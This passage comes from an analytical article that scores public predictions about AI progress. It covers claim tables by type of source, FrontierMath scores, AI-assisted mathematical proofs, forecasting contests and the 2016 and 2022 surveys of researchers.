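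| S6 | Jan 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Gizmodo | AI broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 | 31 Dec 2027 | Company leader | Flat | Direct | Open |
| S7 | 10 Mar 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Council on Foreign Relations | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | 10 Sept 2025 | Company leader | Hedged | Direct | Not yet (slip factor at least 2.6) |
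| S8 | 10 Mar 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Council on Foreign Relations | AI writes essentially all code in 12 months | 10 Mar 2026 | Company leader | Hedged | Direct | Not yet (slip factor at least 1.3) |
| S9 | 10 Apr 2025 | Eric Schmidt, formerly Google | SAN | AI replaces the vast majority of programmers in one year | 10 Apr 2026 | Company leader | Flat | Direct | Not yet (slip factor at least 1.5) |
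| S10 | 10 Apr 2025 | Eric Schmidt, formerly Google | SAN | Superintelligence in six years | 10 Apr 2031 | Company leader | Flat | Direct | Open |
| S11 | Late Apr 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Engadget | AI writes most code in 12 to 18 months | Late Oct 2026 | Company leader | Flat | Direct | On time, 2026 (slip factor 0.8) |
| S12 | Jan 2026 | Elon Musk, Tesla and xAI | NDTV | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 31 Dec 2027 | Company leader | Hedged | Direct | Open |
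| S13 | Feb 2026 | Boris Cherny, Anthropic | Fortune | The title "software engineer" starts to go away by the end of the year | 31 Dec 2026 | Company researcher | Hedged | Direct | Open |
| S14 | 23 July 2026 | Elon Musk, SpaceX | The Economist | AI exceeds the sum of human intelligence in about five years | 23 July 2031 | Company leader | Hedged | Direct | Open |

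## Claims that AI would not manage something soon

In mathematics, most forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. In December 2024 the typical AI researcher expected AI to solve its first famous open problem in about 2054, but it did so in 2026. By contrast, Elon Musk's predictions of a machine smarter than any person have been too early each time the date has arrived.

People who collect AI forecasts seldom look for mistaken claims that AI would not manage something soon, and Keenable's list has very few examples. A collector can score such a claim like any other, but first has to work out what the person who made it meant.

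The claim "AI cannot do this now" is about existing systems, so anyone can test it the same day. Readers often mistake it for a forecast. "AI will not do this by 2030" is a forecast and can be judged in the usual way when the date arrives. "AI will never do this by the present method" has no such date, and a speaker faced with a counterexample can reply that the method has changed.

### Chomsky's apple

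The linguist Noam Chomsky made a "never by this method" claim in the New York Times on 8 March 2023, in an essay written with another linguist and an AI researcher. *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023) uses the example of an apple held in the hand. "The apple falls" is a description, and "the apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that any such object would fall because of gravity.

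Chomsky and colleagues argued that chatbots work only with probabilities, so they can learn that the earth is flat as easily as that it is round. They concluded that ChatGPT and similar systems are "constitutionally unable to balance creativity with constraint".

Anyone could test part of this by asking ChatGPT why an apple falls and getting an answer about gravity. If the essay's defenders reply that producing an explanation isn't the same as understanding one, the claim is no longer about what a system can do, and nothing a chatbot typed could count against it. Fortune (2023) worded the claim more like a forecast, reporting that the technology "might never be capable" of the original, thoughtful discussion that people manage. Neither version has a date, so neither is in the claim table.

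### Gates and the plateau

In October 2023 Bill Gates told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that there were many reasons to believe GPT technology, the basis of ChatGPT, had reached a plateau. He didn't expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4, but admitted he could be wrong, according to The Decoder's *Bill Gates does not expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4*. Das (2023) had a much firmer headline, *ChatGPT, Generative AI have peaked, OpenAI’s GPT-5 won’t be much better*.

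GPT-5 disappointed many users when it came out in August 2025, and Woznicki, in *Bill Gates already said 2 years ago*, presented Gates as having predicted this. But many of those users had already been using models newer than GPT-4 for months, so their disappointment is poor evidence about Gates's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.

The wider claim about a plateau held up badly. In late 2024 companies began releasing "reasoning" models, trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The best score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, rose from under 2% in November 2024 to 40% at the end of 2025. Gates could say that he meant only the older method of building ever larger models, and that the later gains came from a new one.

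The verdict on Gates's claim about GPT-5 is "unclear". His example of a big improvement was the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but he named no test for measuring the next jump, and OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to a different model. His claim also ran against his financial interest, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest shareholder.

### FrontierMath

The research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. It has hundreds of new problems that typically take mathematicians with doctorates hours or days, according to Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills*. PC Gamer's *A new math benchmark just dropped* took the models' scores of under 2% to mean that they were "clearly a way off" the reasoning of the best people.

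The Fields Medal-winning mathematician Terence Tao, who had reviewed some of the problems, thought that "in the near term" the only way to solve them without an expert in the field was to pair a semi-expert, such as a graduate student, with AI and algebra software. Creative Collaboration's *New secret math benchmark stumps AI models and PhDs alike* (2024) quotes him in full. "Near term" gives no date, so the claim can't go in the table, but it didn't hold for long. Scientific American reported that by April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini could solve about 20% of the problems, and Todd gives the later scores.

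| Date | Best score | Odds of solving a problem |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Under 2% | Less than 1 to 49 |
| April 2025 | About 20% | 1 to 4 |
| End of 2025 | 40% | 2 to 3 |
| September 2026 | 94% | 16 to 1 |

Tao made a more useful "cannot now" claim in an interview with Epoch AI, because he named a specific weakness that researchers can test for in later models. He said models could suggest plausible strategies for a hard problem but were very bad at learning from an approach that had failed. One likely cause was that mathematicians publish their best proofs and not their failed attempts, so the models had few failures to learn from.

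### Why a score of 2% is hard to read

The problems in a test vary in difficulty, and a model's score is roughly the share it can solve. When almost all of them are far too hard for it, a model can improve a great deal and gain only a point or two. Once it can solve the problems of medium difficulty, the same improvement adds many points.

Suppose a model starts with a score of 2%, which is odds of 1 to 49, and its odds of solving a problem double every three months. If *o* is the odds, the score is *o* / (1 + *o*).

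| Months | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 4% | 8% | 25% | 57% | 84% |

The model gains only about two points in the first three months. Extending that pace in a straight line would give a score of about 17% after two years, but the true score is 84%.

Todd admits to a version of this mistake, as he hadn't fully appreciated that a jump from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. In August 2025 he forecast that the best FrontierMath score would reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most forecasters, yet AI progress was more than three years ahead of his forecast. He also forecast a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and a model scored 53% a year before that date.

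A low score doesn't show that progress will be fast, either. A best score of 2% might still be 2% five years later. Only a second, later score gives any idea of the speed, and the speed can change. On FrontierMath, the odds of a correct answer doubled at least every six weeks or so until April 2025, then about every six months until the end of the year, and then about every two months.

### Thirty years early

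The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Forecasters have often used these problems to ask when AI will do mathematics that nobody has done before.

The 2054 date comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Todd, this was roughly their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind, meaning that the typical respondent thought a solution by then was as likely as not. Someone with that median could still have put the chance of a solution by 2026 at a few per cent, so the forecast isn't quite a claim that AI couldn't do it sooner.

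In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Experts disagreed widely, and a quarter of them put the chance by 2030 at 50% or higher.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hours earlier the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about progress he and Levent Alpöge had made on it. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, played a major role in both projects. The overlap led to a dispute over credit, but this doesn't affect the outcome because the panel had asked only whether AI would solve a problem or substantially help.

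The panel's squared gaps are therefore 0.81 for 2027, 0.64 for 2030 and 0.16 for 2040. They average 0.54, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. The three gaps amount to one bad miss, because a single event settled all the dates. Todd did slightly worse for 2027, with a squared gap of 0.86, because he had put the chance at 7%.

Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires that AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters give a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. They could still be right under these conditions, even though AI has already done what most people would take the question to mean.

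In August 2025, *The Mathematician's Assistant* described AI resolving major conjectures as "a distant prospect", 13 months before the Navier–Stokes announcement. Eric Schmidt was one of the few who expected such fast progress. Todd recalls that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt's forecast about programmers, made three months earlier, was badly wrong. The July forecast may have done better because of its subject rather than any improvement in his judgment. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning, while replacing programmers also depends on what their employers want.

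### What AI solved in 2026

Olympiad results had already shown fast progress. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems came within one point of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and in 2025 several systems scored high enough for gold, according to *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025).

In May 2026 AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), one mathematician wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the Annals of Mathematics, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". He thought no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard. He raised the possibility that AI still could not find proofs that need a long chain of ideas, but doubted that such a limit would last two years. He bet that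 AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked.

Many solutions appeared over the summer. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) counts 717 records of named open problems in papers whose authors made substantial use of AI. Of these, 103 remained open and 93 were partly resolved, which leaves at most 521 (73%) fully resolved. That percentage is not AI's success rate on the open problems it tries, because mathematicians rarely write a paper about a problem on which AI got nowhere. Some of the solutions may also owe more to the human authors than to the AI.

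Epoch AI's separate list of open problems avoids the first difficulty, because its compilers chose the problems before anyone knew which ones AI could solve. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) gives the position in autumn 2026:

| Importance of the problem | Solved | Posed |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 6 | 22 |
| Solid result | 2 | 18 |
| Major advance | 1 | 6 |
| Breakthrough | 1 | 3 |
| All | 10 | 49 |

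AI solved five of the ten alone, and people working with AI solved the other five. The overall rate of 20% is far below the 94% on the ordinary FrontierMath problems, whose writers already knew the answers. Some gap was to be expected, since open problems have usually defeated the people who tried them. Anyone who had predicted that high test scores would not carry over fully to research would have been right.

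Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported on 12 August 2026 that Claude had made significant progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis but had not proved the hypothesis itself. This was a correct claim about what AI could not do at the time. On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis.

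Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a standard estimate. Alpöge guided the search for a proof and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community announced its "full confidence" in it, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

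Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but can't yet explain why, because nobody has produced a version of the proof that people can follow. Alpöge's attempt passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

The proof is also relevant to Chomsky's argument that chatbots cannot balance creativity with constraint. Proving a theorem takes something close to that balance, because it requires invention within strict rules. He could answer that the constraint came from Lean, a separate program that checks every step.

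In July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal that year, predicted that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and definitions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports the prediction but disputes the fear that mathematicians will then have nothing to do. On this view, the purpose of mathematics is to find important truths and understand how they connect, and proofs only confirm discoveries. AI could take over a central task of mathematicians without replacing them, as with radiologists.

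### Doubts that held up

Doubters have been much more accurate about the economy. In March 2025 Todd wrote that most of it would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". It had done so by the time he reviewed his forecasts in October 2026, and most other forecasters had also expected this.

Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later led Tesla's self-driving team, objected in October 2025 to calling 2025 the "year of agents". He preferred "the decade of agents", because there was "so much work to be done". He was right about 2025, but agents improved so quickly on the Remote Labor Index in 2026 that a decade may be too long an estimate.

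Karpathy also expected AI to spread so gradually that nobody could pick it out in economic output figures, just as nobody can pick out computers or mobile phones. Understanding AI supports him with the economist Paul David's history of the electric motor. Manufacturers first sold motors in the 1880s, but factories did not use them widely until the 1920s because owners had arranged their machines around a single shaft driven by a steam engine and had to redesign their buildings to benefit much from motors. If AI spreads in the same way, a forecast of small economic effects within a few years can come true however capable the systems are.

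Marcus's complaint that chatbots are prone to errors was also fair. But in a 2025 New York Times article he supported it with a finding that 95% of companies running AI trials had seen little or no return. According to Understanding AI, that rate applied to custom tools built or bought for particular tasks, while trials of general-purpose models such as ChatGPT led to successful use 40% of the time. Marcus was recommending specialised tools over general ones, so the finding gave him little support.

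He is also often quoted as predicting that by the end of 2025 there would be no artificial general intelligence and AI would have replaced fewer than one worker in ten. Both predictions were correct, though the claim table omits them because they have not been traced. Neither was difficult, since they only required 2025 to be much like 2024.

### Claim table

The main tally excludes N3 and N8, which are group forecasts, and N6, which repeats Todd's subject from N5. A stated chance below 50% counts as a doubt, so the verdict is "overtaken" if the event happens before the due date. The due date for N4 is the day Todd scored himself, because "for a while" gives no date. Gates is listed as a company leader, as Schmidt was.

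| No. | Date | Speaker | Outlet | Claim | Due date | Source type | Wording | Stake | Verdict and year achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | Oct 2023 | Bill Gates, formerly Microsoft | Handelsblatt | GPT-5 will not be much better than GPT-4 | Aug 2025, when GPT-5 came out | Company leader | Hedged | None apparent | Unclear |
| N2 | Oct 2023 | Bill Gates, formerly Microsoft | Handelsblatt | AI reliable enough for drug development or health advice in two to five years | Oct 2028 | Company leader | Hedged | Direct | Open |
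| N3 | Dec 2024 | Survey of AI researchers | AI Impacts | Even odds that AI solves a famous open problem by about 2054 | 2054 | Academic | Numerical | None apparent | Overtaken, 2026 (slip factor 0.06) |
| N4 | Mar 2025 | Benjamin Todd | His article on AI timelines | Most of the economy continues as normal for a while | 24 Oct 2026 | Commentator | Hedged | None apparent | On time |
| N5 | Aug 2025 | Benjamin Todd | Forecasting panel | Best FrontierMath score is 32% at the end of 2026 | 31 Dec 2026 | Commentator | Hedged | None apparent | Overtaken, 2026 |
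| N6 | Before Sept 2026, recalled Oct 2026 | Benjamin Todd | His newsletter | 7% chance that AI solves a Millennium problem by Dec 2027 | 31 Dec 2027 | Commentator | Numerical | None apparent | Overtaken, 2026 (squared gap 0.86) |
| N7 | Oct 2025 | Andrej Karpathy | Dwarkesh Patel's podcast | AI agents will take a decade, not a year | Oct 2035 | Commentator | Hedged | None apparent | Open |
| N8 | Nov 2025 | Panel of AI experts | *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* | 10% chance that AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium problem by 2027 | 31 Dec 2027 | Commentator | Numerical | None apparent | Overtaken, 2026 (squared gap 0.81) |
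| N9 | July 2026 | Jacob Tsimerman | Lecture in Philadelphia | AI superhuman at mathematics within a few years | July 2031 | Academic | Flat | None apparent | Open |

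## Did the type of source predict accuracy?

Academics, commentators and expert panels raised most of the doubts about AI, and company leaders made nearly all the promises. Very few of the settled claims came from anyone other than a company leader, which limits any comparison by speaker.

The five claim tables have 52 rows. The main tally drops 14, mostly repeats. Of the other 38, 14 are still open and four are unclear. Another two have already failed, before their due dates: Brooks's claim that a Tesla taxi without a steering wheel was years away, and Todd's forecast for FrontierMath. Hit rates count only claims whose due dates have passed, so they leave these two out for now. That leaves 18 claims. The last column gives the Wilson range for each group.

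| Source type | On time | Late | Not yet | Overtaken | Hit rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leader | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 25% | 9% to 53% |
| Company researcher | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 21% to 100% |
| Academic | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 9% to 91% |
| Commentator | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 67% | 21% to 94% |
| Government | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None | None |
| All | 7 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 39% | 20% to 61% |

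Company leaders have the lowest hit rate, with three hits in twelve claims, but all the ranges overlap. The other sources combined have four hits in six claims. If the seven hits had fallen at random among the 18 claims, the other sources would have got four or more about 12% of the time.

Small delays also affect the verdicts. IBM's prediction about a quiz match and Zuckerberg's about a mid-level engineer both came true soon after their deadlines. Allowing speakers a quarter more time than they asked for would give the leaders five hits in twelve.

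### Source and subject are tangled

| Subject | Company leaders: on time / settled | Everyone else: on time / settled |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 2 / 5 | 2 / 2 |
| Games, speech, translation and images | 1 / 3 | 1 / 2 |
| Medicine and robots | None | 0 / 1 |
| Software, office work and machines smarter than people | 0 / 4 | None |
| Claims that AI would not manage something | None | 1 / 1 |

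Company leaders made five of the seven settled claims about cars and all four about software and office work. Their poor overall accuracy could therefore mean that leaders forecast badly, or that they talk about subjects that everyone forecasts badly.

Only the first two rows allow a comparison. If the type of speaker made no difference and the hits in each subject fell at random, everyone else would average about 1.9 hits from their four claims in those rows. They had three, and chance alone would produce three or more about a quarter of the time. Comparing claims on the same subject therefore shrinks the gap to about one claim.

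The speakers also differed in what they predicted. All twelve claims by leaders said that AI would do something, while four of the other six said that it wouldn't, or that little would change. Three of those four skeptical claims came true, compared with four of the 14 promises made by leaders and others combined. General Motors and Thrun gave opposing answers to the same question in 2008, so the table counts one outcome twice, once against the leaders and once for the academics.

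Two of the leaders' accurate claims, by Barra and Waymo, were about their own products, which were already in development. Without those two, one in ten of the leaders' claims was accurate.

### Forecasters who had to give numbers

In forecasting contests and panels, different kinds of people answer the same question, which rarely happens in newspapers. Many of these contests and panels include superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier contests, mostly on geopolitics.

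According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two passed $100 billion in July. AI experts also underestimated AI, but by less. The heads of AI companies overestimated it slightly, as what they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

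Todd's rule for company leaders amounts to a slip factor of one to three. The twelve leaders' claims in the tables have a median slip factor of at least 1.2, and the exact median is unknown because half of the claims haven't come true. The two records are therefore consistent, although Todd's headline is about underestimated progress and the claims in the tables have a hit rate of 25%.

The most careful comparison of experts with superforecasters comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which brought together 169 people in 2022 for a contest on threats to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the contest rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions.

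Four of the results concerned AI tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the chance that each group had put on what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
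| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Over many questions, an unbiased group would assign an average probability of about 50% to results at least as good as the actual ones. Both groups' averages were well below that, and the superforecasters' was lower. But all four results depend on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one large miss than to four separate ones.

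Over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the contest were 0.18 standard deviations apart. The median of many people's forecasts was more accurate than a single forecaster by about one standard deviation, more than five times that gap. Newspapers usually quote one person at a time, but a reporter who wanted an accurate forecast would apparently gain more by asking a dozen people than by choosing the right kind of person.

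Individual experts and superforecasters also failed to beat two crude rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

The institute also runs LEAP, the panel that underestimated AI's progress on the Millennium problems. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel includes more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public, who have answered monthly surveys since June 2025. Most of the questions are about 2030 or 2040, so few of the forecasts have been scored yet.

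The panel's forecasts on one question already look too low. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task, as measured by METR, that any model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. Todd had forecast six hours, which he thinks is on track.

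The pattern is similar for the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro. Only a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of 60% or more on its hard problems by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd reports that the best score at the end of 2025 was 53%.

Newspapers misinterpreted one LEAP figure. Gizmodo reported that experts gave a "rapid progress" scenario for 2030 a 23% chance. But LEAP had asked its experts to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world looked most like that scenario, and their average answer was 23%. The institute behind LEAP had also described the figure as a probability, and changed its wording after a reader objected.

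### Benchmarks, revenue and a scenario

Contests among self-selected forecasters show less bias. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored 69 questions commissioned by Open Philanthropy. Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and too much growth in computing power and the number of research papers, but these errors roughly cancelled out. About 70% of the forecasts beat a guess that treated every possible value as equally likely, but the average score was well below Metaculus's usual standard.

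Metaculus found a clearer advantage on its 88 numerical AI questions, where its users' combined forecast scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for the same kind of flat guess (lower is better). Giving more weight to people with good records had helped on yes-or-no questions, but it made the score on the numerical ones slightly worse, at 0.103.

The forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* came closest on benchmarks. Most of the 421 were early-career AI professionals, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were too low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks (62% forecast, 82% actual), and somewhat too high on a test of fixing software bugs (88% forecast, 81% actual).

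The forecasters did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Forecasters who thought human-level AI was near were no more accurate than those who thought it was further off.

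Cotra finished third in that contest, but the software forecasts she made in January 2026 soon proved too low.

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might progress to superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, its lead authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated that the things they could measure had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a slip factor of about 1.5. In July they revised the estimate to about 75%, a slip factor of about 1.3. They gave themselves these modest grades even though they had more to lose from a strict grade than most people in this section.

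Individual predictions varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted a best score of 85% on the bug-fixing test by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while its market value reached $500 billion months later than predicted. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given a pace of 75% in February, but that average was judged a worse guide.

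AI 2027 also described the course of events its forecasters thought most likely. Their median dates were later, so the scenario probably makes them look hastier than they were.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the use of benchmarks to judge forecasts. OpenAI and Google have published estimates of how long a task their models can complete in the companies' own daily work. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths in the original AI 2027 scenario are more than 100 times as long as either company's estimate. A forecast that is nearly right about benchmarks can therefore be far wrong about the messy work they are meant to represent.

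### The 2016 survey against later events

The best long-run check on academics is a 2016 survey in which Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. About four in five of the researchers worked in universities. In 2023, Alexander graded their answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found that, as a group, they had been too early on six milestones and too late on six. Only one result fell outside the range that the researchers were 90% sure of: AI had still not beaten the best human players at the video game Angry Birds.

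Then he graded a repeat survey from the summer of 2022, which used the same questions and definition of an expert. Nine milestones came sooner than these researchers expected, and none came later. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey closed and met five milestones that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

Alexander's explanation is that people asked about a hard task choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year it is. A task that sounds about six years away would get that answer in both 2016 and 2022. If everyone had answered that way, the median predicted date would have moved six years later between the surveys, but it moved half that, three years.

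The success in 2016 may therefore owe something to luck and to the choice of figures. Alexander's most striking example is a high-school history essay, which the researchers supposedly predicted for exactly the right year, 2023. Grace and colleagues put the forecast at 2026, probably because they combined the answers to two versions of the question. By that figure, the forecast was three years too late.

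The researchers' forecasts for mathematics were much less accurate. In 2016 they expected that in 2066 AI would prove theorems fit for the top journals, and in 2022 they expected this in 2037. AI reached that standard in May 2026, when it disproved the unit distance conjecture.

A bigger survey would not correct this kind of error, because the respondents shared it. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. A sample that large shows very precisely what the field believes, including any mistake that most of the field is making.

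### Too early on cars, nearly right on chatbots

Car executives' predictions were off by years, while those of AI company heads were, according to Todd, off by months. Part of the difference comes from how far ahead each group was predicting.

| Claim | Time promised | Delay | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors: driverless cars for sale | 10 years | At least 8.9 years | At least 1.9 |
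| Brin: people can experience driverless cars | 5 years | 3 years | 1.6 |
| Zuckerberg: AI as a mid-level engineer | About 1 year | 2 months | 1.2 |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | 6 months | At least 9.6 months | At least 2.6 |
| Schmidt: AI replaces most programmers | 1 year | At least 6 months | At least 1.5 |

The car companies' forecasts look far worse than the AI companies' when the error is measured in years, but about the same when it is measured as a share of the time promised. Including Brooks's list of 2017 forecasts, none of which has come true by his strict definition, would raise the car companies' figures, so some difference probably remains.

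In the forecasting contest of 2022, whether experts or superforecasters were more accurate depended on the subject. Experts were more optimistic about both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Driverless cars are more like carbon-removal machines than software, since a company has to build them, insure them and persuade a city to accept them.

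The 2016 survey points the same way. Researchers were too early on folding laundry and too late on transcribing speech.

The two surveys of researchers show that the period also matters. Both used the same questions and similar respondents, but the forecasts in one were fair up to 2023, while those in the other were far too slow. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Because the faster trend held, anyone who had assumed it would looked perceptive, whether or not their reasons were good.

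The period in which a claim was made can't fully explain its accuracy, however. In October 2025, in the middle of the boom, Musk promised 500 taxis in Austin but fell far short.

Company heads see their models before the public does, and there is some evidence that this makes their claims about their own companies more accurate. Barra and Waymo were right about their own products, and Amodei's forecast about code was much closer to the truth at Anthropic than at other companies.

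If insiders know something others don't, it should also show up in the forecasts of people who work in the industry, but so far it doesn't. *Introducing LEAP* compares the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists on every question where one answer meant faster progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) found a significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. The test is weak for the leading laboratories, because only 20 of the 76 industry panellists work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

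Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who co-wrote the 2014 study of famous AI predictions, told Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are probably more likely to join the companies pursuing them. If he is right, the heads of AI companies will tend to sound hopeful, and their predictions will look more accurate when progress is fast than when it is slow, even if they know no more than anyone else.

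Their accuracy also depends heavily on which of their claims are scored. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Musk as saying that superintelligence would arrive in 2025 or "next year for sure", and Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI, as saying that by the next year AI would probably do any job on a screen better, faster and more cheaply than a person. Both predictions are due at the end of December 2026, and both look certain to fail. The same list includes Schmidt's prediction that world-class AI mathematicians would likely emerge within a year, which was close to right.

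"Nearly right on language models" therefore describes the narrow claims, about tests and specific skills. The sweeping ones have been about as inaccurate as the promises about cars. Another large claim by a company can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that Anthropic told the American government in March 2025 that it expected systems matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, a prediction Redwood doubted.

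The subject and period of the claims explain most of the difference in accuracy between the two types of source, and the time span of the predictions explains some of the rest. Inside knowledge seems to help sources predict their own company's schedule, but little else. With 18 claims whose outcomes are known, chance alone could explain the difference between source types.

### Tetlock's famous experts

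Tetlock spent about two decades collecting political and economic predictions from specialists and comparing them with what happened. The specialists were barely better than "dart-throwing chimps", according to the summary of his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026). Tetlock also found that the experts the media called on most were more overconfident than lesser-known colleagues and, if anything, less accurate. He thought that seeing everything through one big idea helps people tell the clear, confident stories that suit reporters, but also makes them slow to notice when they are wrong.

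The finding seems to hold for cars and jobs, where confident and much-quoted executives did badly. It holds less well for AI benchmarks, where the little-known experts on the panels underestimated progress by more than the famous heads of laboratories did. The superforecasters, whom Tetlock had picked for their accuracy on other subjects, often underestimated it by even more.

The likely reason is that dramatic change is less common in politics than it has been on AI benchmarks since 2022. Most of the political upheavals that pundits predict never happen, so experts who expect them are usually wrong and cautious experts usually look accurate. On AI benchmarks, cautious forecasts have tended to be wrong.

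The claim tables and surveys can't show whether well-known sources were more accurate. Nearly everyone in the tables is well known, because newspapers quoted them. Grace and colleagues found that neither a researcher's seniority nor their number of citations was associated with an earlier or later predicted date for human-level AI. Where researchers had studied as undergraduates made a far bigger difference. Those who had studied in Asia predicted it in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America predicted it in 74. The survey can't show whether fame predicts accuracy, because citations measure fame among scientists rather than the public, and predictions for dates still decades away can't yet be checked.

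LEAP could provide a proper test. It records probabilities from hundreds of named specialists, some of whom appear in newspapers every week and others never. Anyone with access to a newspaper archive could count each specialist's mentions now, before the results are in, and compare the counts with the specialists' forecasting scores when the 2030 questions are resolved.

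## Did hedged wording predict accuracy?

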